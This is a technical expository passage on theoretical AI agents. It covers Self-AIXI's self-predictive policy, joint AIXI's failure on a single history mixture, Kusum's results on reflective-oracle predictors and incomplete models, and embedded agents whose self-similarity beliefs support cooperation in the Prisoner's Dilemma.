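AIXI assumes that it will make the best possible choice in every later cycle, and it has to work out all those choices before it can make the first. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace this planning with a prediction of what the agent will in fact do. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a universal mixture ξ of environments and a second mixture ζ of policies. The second mixture learns from the agent's own actions just as the first learns from its observations. The agent then follows the rule

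$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_{a} Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

where *h* is the history and *Q* is the expected reward from taking action *a* now and then acting as ζ predicts.

Suppose going right earns 6, while going left leads to a button that earns 10 if the agent presses it and nothing if it doesn't. AIXI goes left, because it knows it will press the button. If Self-AIXI's self-model gives a 50% chance that the agent will press the button, going left is worth only 5, so the agent goes right. If the agent learns from other situations that it usually presses rewarding buttons, and the chance rises to 90%, going left is worth 9, so the agent goes left.

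The agent optimises only its next action, but its self-model learns from that improved action and predicts better behaviour in future, which raises the standard for the next choice. Catt and colleagues compare this to game-playing systems such as MuZero, which train a network to predict the moves a slow search would choose. They also tested a practical approximation of Self-AIXI against a similar approximation of AIXI. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in two.

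Their main theorem says that the agent's expected shortfall compared with AIXI disappears in the long run:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^{*}_{\xi}(h) - V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h)\big] \to 0$$

*V*\* is the value of the best policy under the mixture of environments, and the other term is the value of Self-AIXI's policy. The theorem requires three things:

- The true environment is in the mixture of environments.
- Self-AIXI's own policy is in the mixture of policies.
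- The agent is "sensible off-policy", which means that its shortfall after the worst action it could take is not much larger than after the actions it does take.

The button shows why the last condition matters. If the self-model never learns what the agent would do after going left, the agent may go right forever. It soon predicts its own behaviour perfectly, and no single change of action looks worthwhile, but it still earns 6 instead of 10. Its shortfall is 0 after going right and 5 after going left, so the condition fails. How much larger the condition allows the shortfall to be depends on how heavily the agent discounts the future. If a reward loses a tenth of its value per step of delay, the limit is about 11%. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in exotic cases. Wyeth and colleagues call the condition slightly unnatural and note that nobody has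 shown that it holds for any pair of classes.

The second condition is realizability applied to the agent itself, meaning that its mixture must include its own policy. Catt and colleagues suggest adding the missing policy with some weight, but doing so changes the mixture, which changes the agent's choices and therefore the policy that was missing. Reflective oracles avoid this circularity. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if all policies can consult one, the class contains both a universal self-model and a version of Self-AIXI that uses it.

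Self-AIXI saves some computation because it can estimate an average over predicted futures from a sample, without searching for the best choice in each. But both mixtures are universal in their exact form, so the agent is no more computable than its predictions.

### One mixture for actions and percepts

Self-AIXI keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the world. The most direct way to join them is to predict the whole history, both actions and percepts, as one sequence with one universal mixture. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. People had usually assumed it would fail, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail.

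In joint AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Suppose one hypothesis gives each actual percept a probability of 1 but each actual action only 0.5, while another gives each percept 0.6 and each action 0.9. In each cycle, the first hypothesis's weight is multiplied by 0.5 · 1 = 0.5 and the second's by 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.54. After 100 cycles, the second's weight relative to the first has grown by a factor of about 2,200, although it is much worse at predicting the results of actions. AIXI would use only the percept probabilities, 1 and 0.6, so the second hypothesis would soon have almost no weight.

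A universal mixture also contains a hypothesis that combines the strengths of both, so this doesn't prove that joint AIXI fails. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it does by using the copied-bit sequence, which the ordinary universal mixture can't learn. They treat the unpredictable bits as actions and the copies as rewards, which gives a very simple environment where action 1 earns 1 and action 0 earns 0. But for a suitable sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives to the correct rewards so far shrinks towards 0. With AIXI's mixture, this probability never falls below the weight of the simple environment.

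Normalising the mixture, which means rescaling it so that its probabilities add up to 1, solves part of the problem. If the environment is computable and involves no chance, the normalised mixture learns to predict the environment's percepts for every sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with chance, but the question is open. They have no bound on how fast the mixture learns.

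They also don't know whether the failure would ever occur in practice. The proof uses actions chosen to mislead the mixture, and joint AIXI may never choose such actions. But its policy isn't among the hypotheses in its own mixture, so no theorem rules them out. A reflective oracle would make the agent's own behaviour realizable.

### Rules that cover only some of the bits

Kusum shows that the oracle also helps when some of the data fall outside every hypothesis. An incomplete model is a rule that constrains some bits but not others. Two examples are "every second bit copies the one before it" and "after two 1s in a row, the next bit is a 1 with a probability between 60% and 70%".

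The proof relies on the universal predictor being on its own list. Given an incomplete model, Kusum builds a hypothesis that copies the predictor's own probabilities wherever the model allows them. Where the predictor's probability falls outside the permitted range, the hypothesis moves it to the nearest permitted value. Any program with the oracle can do this, so the new hypothesis is on the list, and the predictor can't do much worse than it does. The two differ only where the predictor violates the model, so the violations have to be limited. For an incomplete model *I*, let *d_t* be the distance between the predictor's probability at step *t* and the permitted range. If the data obey the model, then

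$$2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^{\,2}\Big] \le (K(I) + C)\,\ln 2$$

where *K*(*I*) is the length of the shortest description of the model's bounds and *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. If *K*(*I*) + *C* is 100 bits, the predictor will on average be more than 10 percentage points outside the range at most about 3,500 times, however long the sequence is.

The rule can involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter left this case open for the ordinary mixture, and Kusum's result resolves it only for the reflective predictor. An agent that uses this predictor for its whole history will therefore learn how a computable environment responds to the actions it takes, even if none of the hypotheses includes whatever chooses those actions. It may still be wrong about actions it never takes.

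Kusum also proves that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, meaning that if it keeps giving 1 a probability of around 70%, about 70% of those bits turn out to be 1s. Logical inductors have a related property.

Kusum constructs a version of the predictor that contains complete descriptions of every hypothesis in its class, including itself, in the sense that one can compute them all from its probabilities. It stores them in its predictions for histories that consist of some number of 1s followed by a 0. To store a probability *p*, it predicts a 1 after the chosen history with probability 1/3 + *p*/3. Any sequence passes through at most one of these histories, so the storage affects at most one prediction and adds very little to the predictor's error. But the bounds in these theorems apply to errors and bits, not to running time.

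### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues replace environments with universes, which are programs that generate everything in the history, including the agent's own actions. Because the agent is uncertain which universe it lives in, it is also uncertain about itself. Self-AIXI is uncertain about itself too, but it assumes that its policy and environment are independent. Without that assumption, an agent's own choice can be evidence about what other agents will do.

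In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the agent believes that with probability *s* the other player will make the same choice as it does, whatever that choice is. With the usual rewards, cooperating is worth 3*s*, and defecting is worth *s* + 4(1 - *s*). Cooperating is better if

$$3s > 4 - 3s, \qquad \text{that is, if } s > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

An agent that knows it faces an exact copy has *s* = 1, so it cooperates. Philosophers call this reasoning evidential decision theory, in which an agent picks the action that would be the best news about the world. The agents in *Reflective Oracles* use causal decision theory, which counts only an action's effects, so they defect. Both types can predict a copy of themselves and differ only in how they use the prediction.

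An agent whose hypotheses include itself can learn from observation that another agent behaves as it does, whereas earlier work on cooperation between similar programs often lets the players read each other's code. The prior makes this easier to learn because it favors universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. If an agent takes 10,000 bits to describe, a second copy needs only an instruction to repeat the first, while an unrelated agent might need another 10,000 bits. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent always expects some connection between its own policy and its environment.

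They also prove that if each agent's hypotheses include the true universe, the agents' behaviour approaches what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent plays a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. The equilibrium is subjective because these beliefs only have to fit what the agents have seen. Two copies that have always defected have no direct evidence of what would happen if one of them cooperated, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will ever cooperate.

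To ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses, Meulemans and colleagues again use reflective oracles, which leaves the running time unlimited. They compare their agents to current AI systems built on foundation models, large networks that learn to predict many kinds of sequences, because these systems also use a single model to predict both observations and their own actions. Such a network runs for a fixed amount of time per prediction and has no oracle, so nothing guarantees that it can represent a world that contains it.
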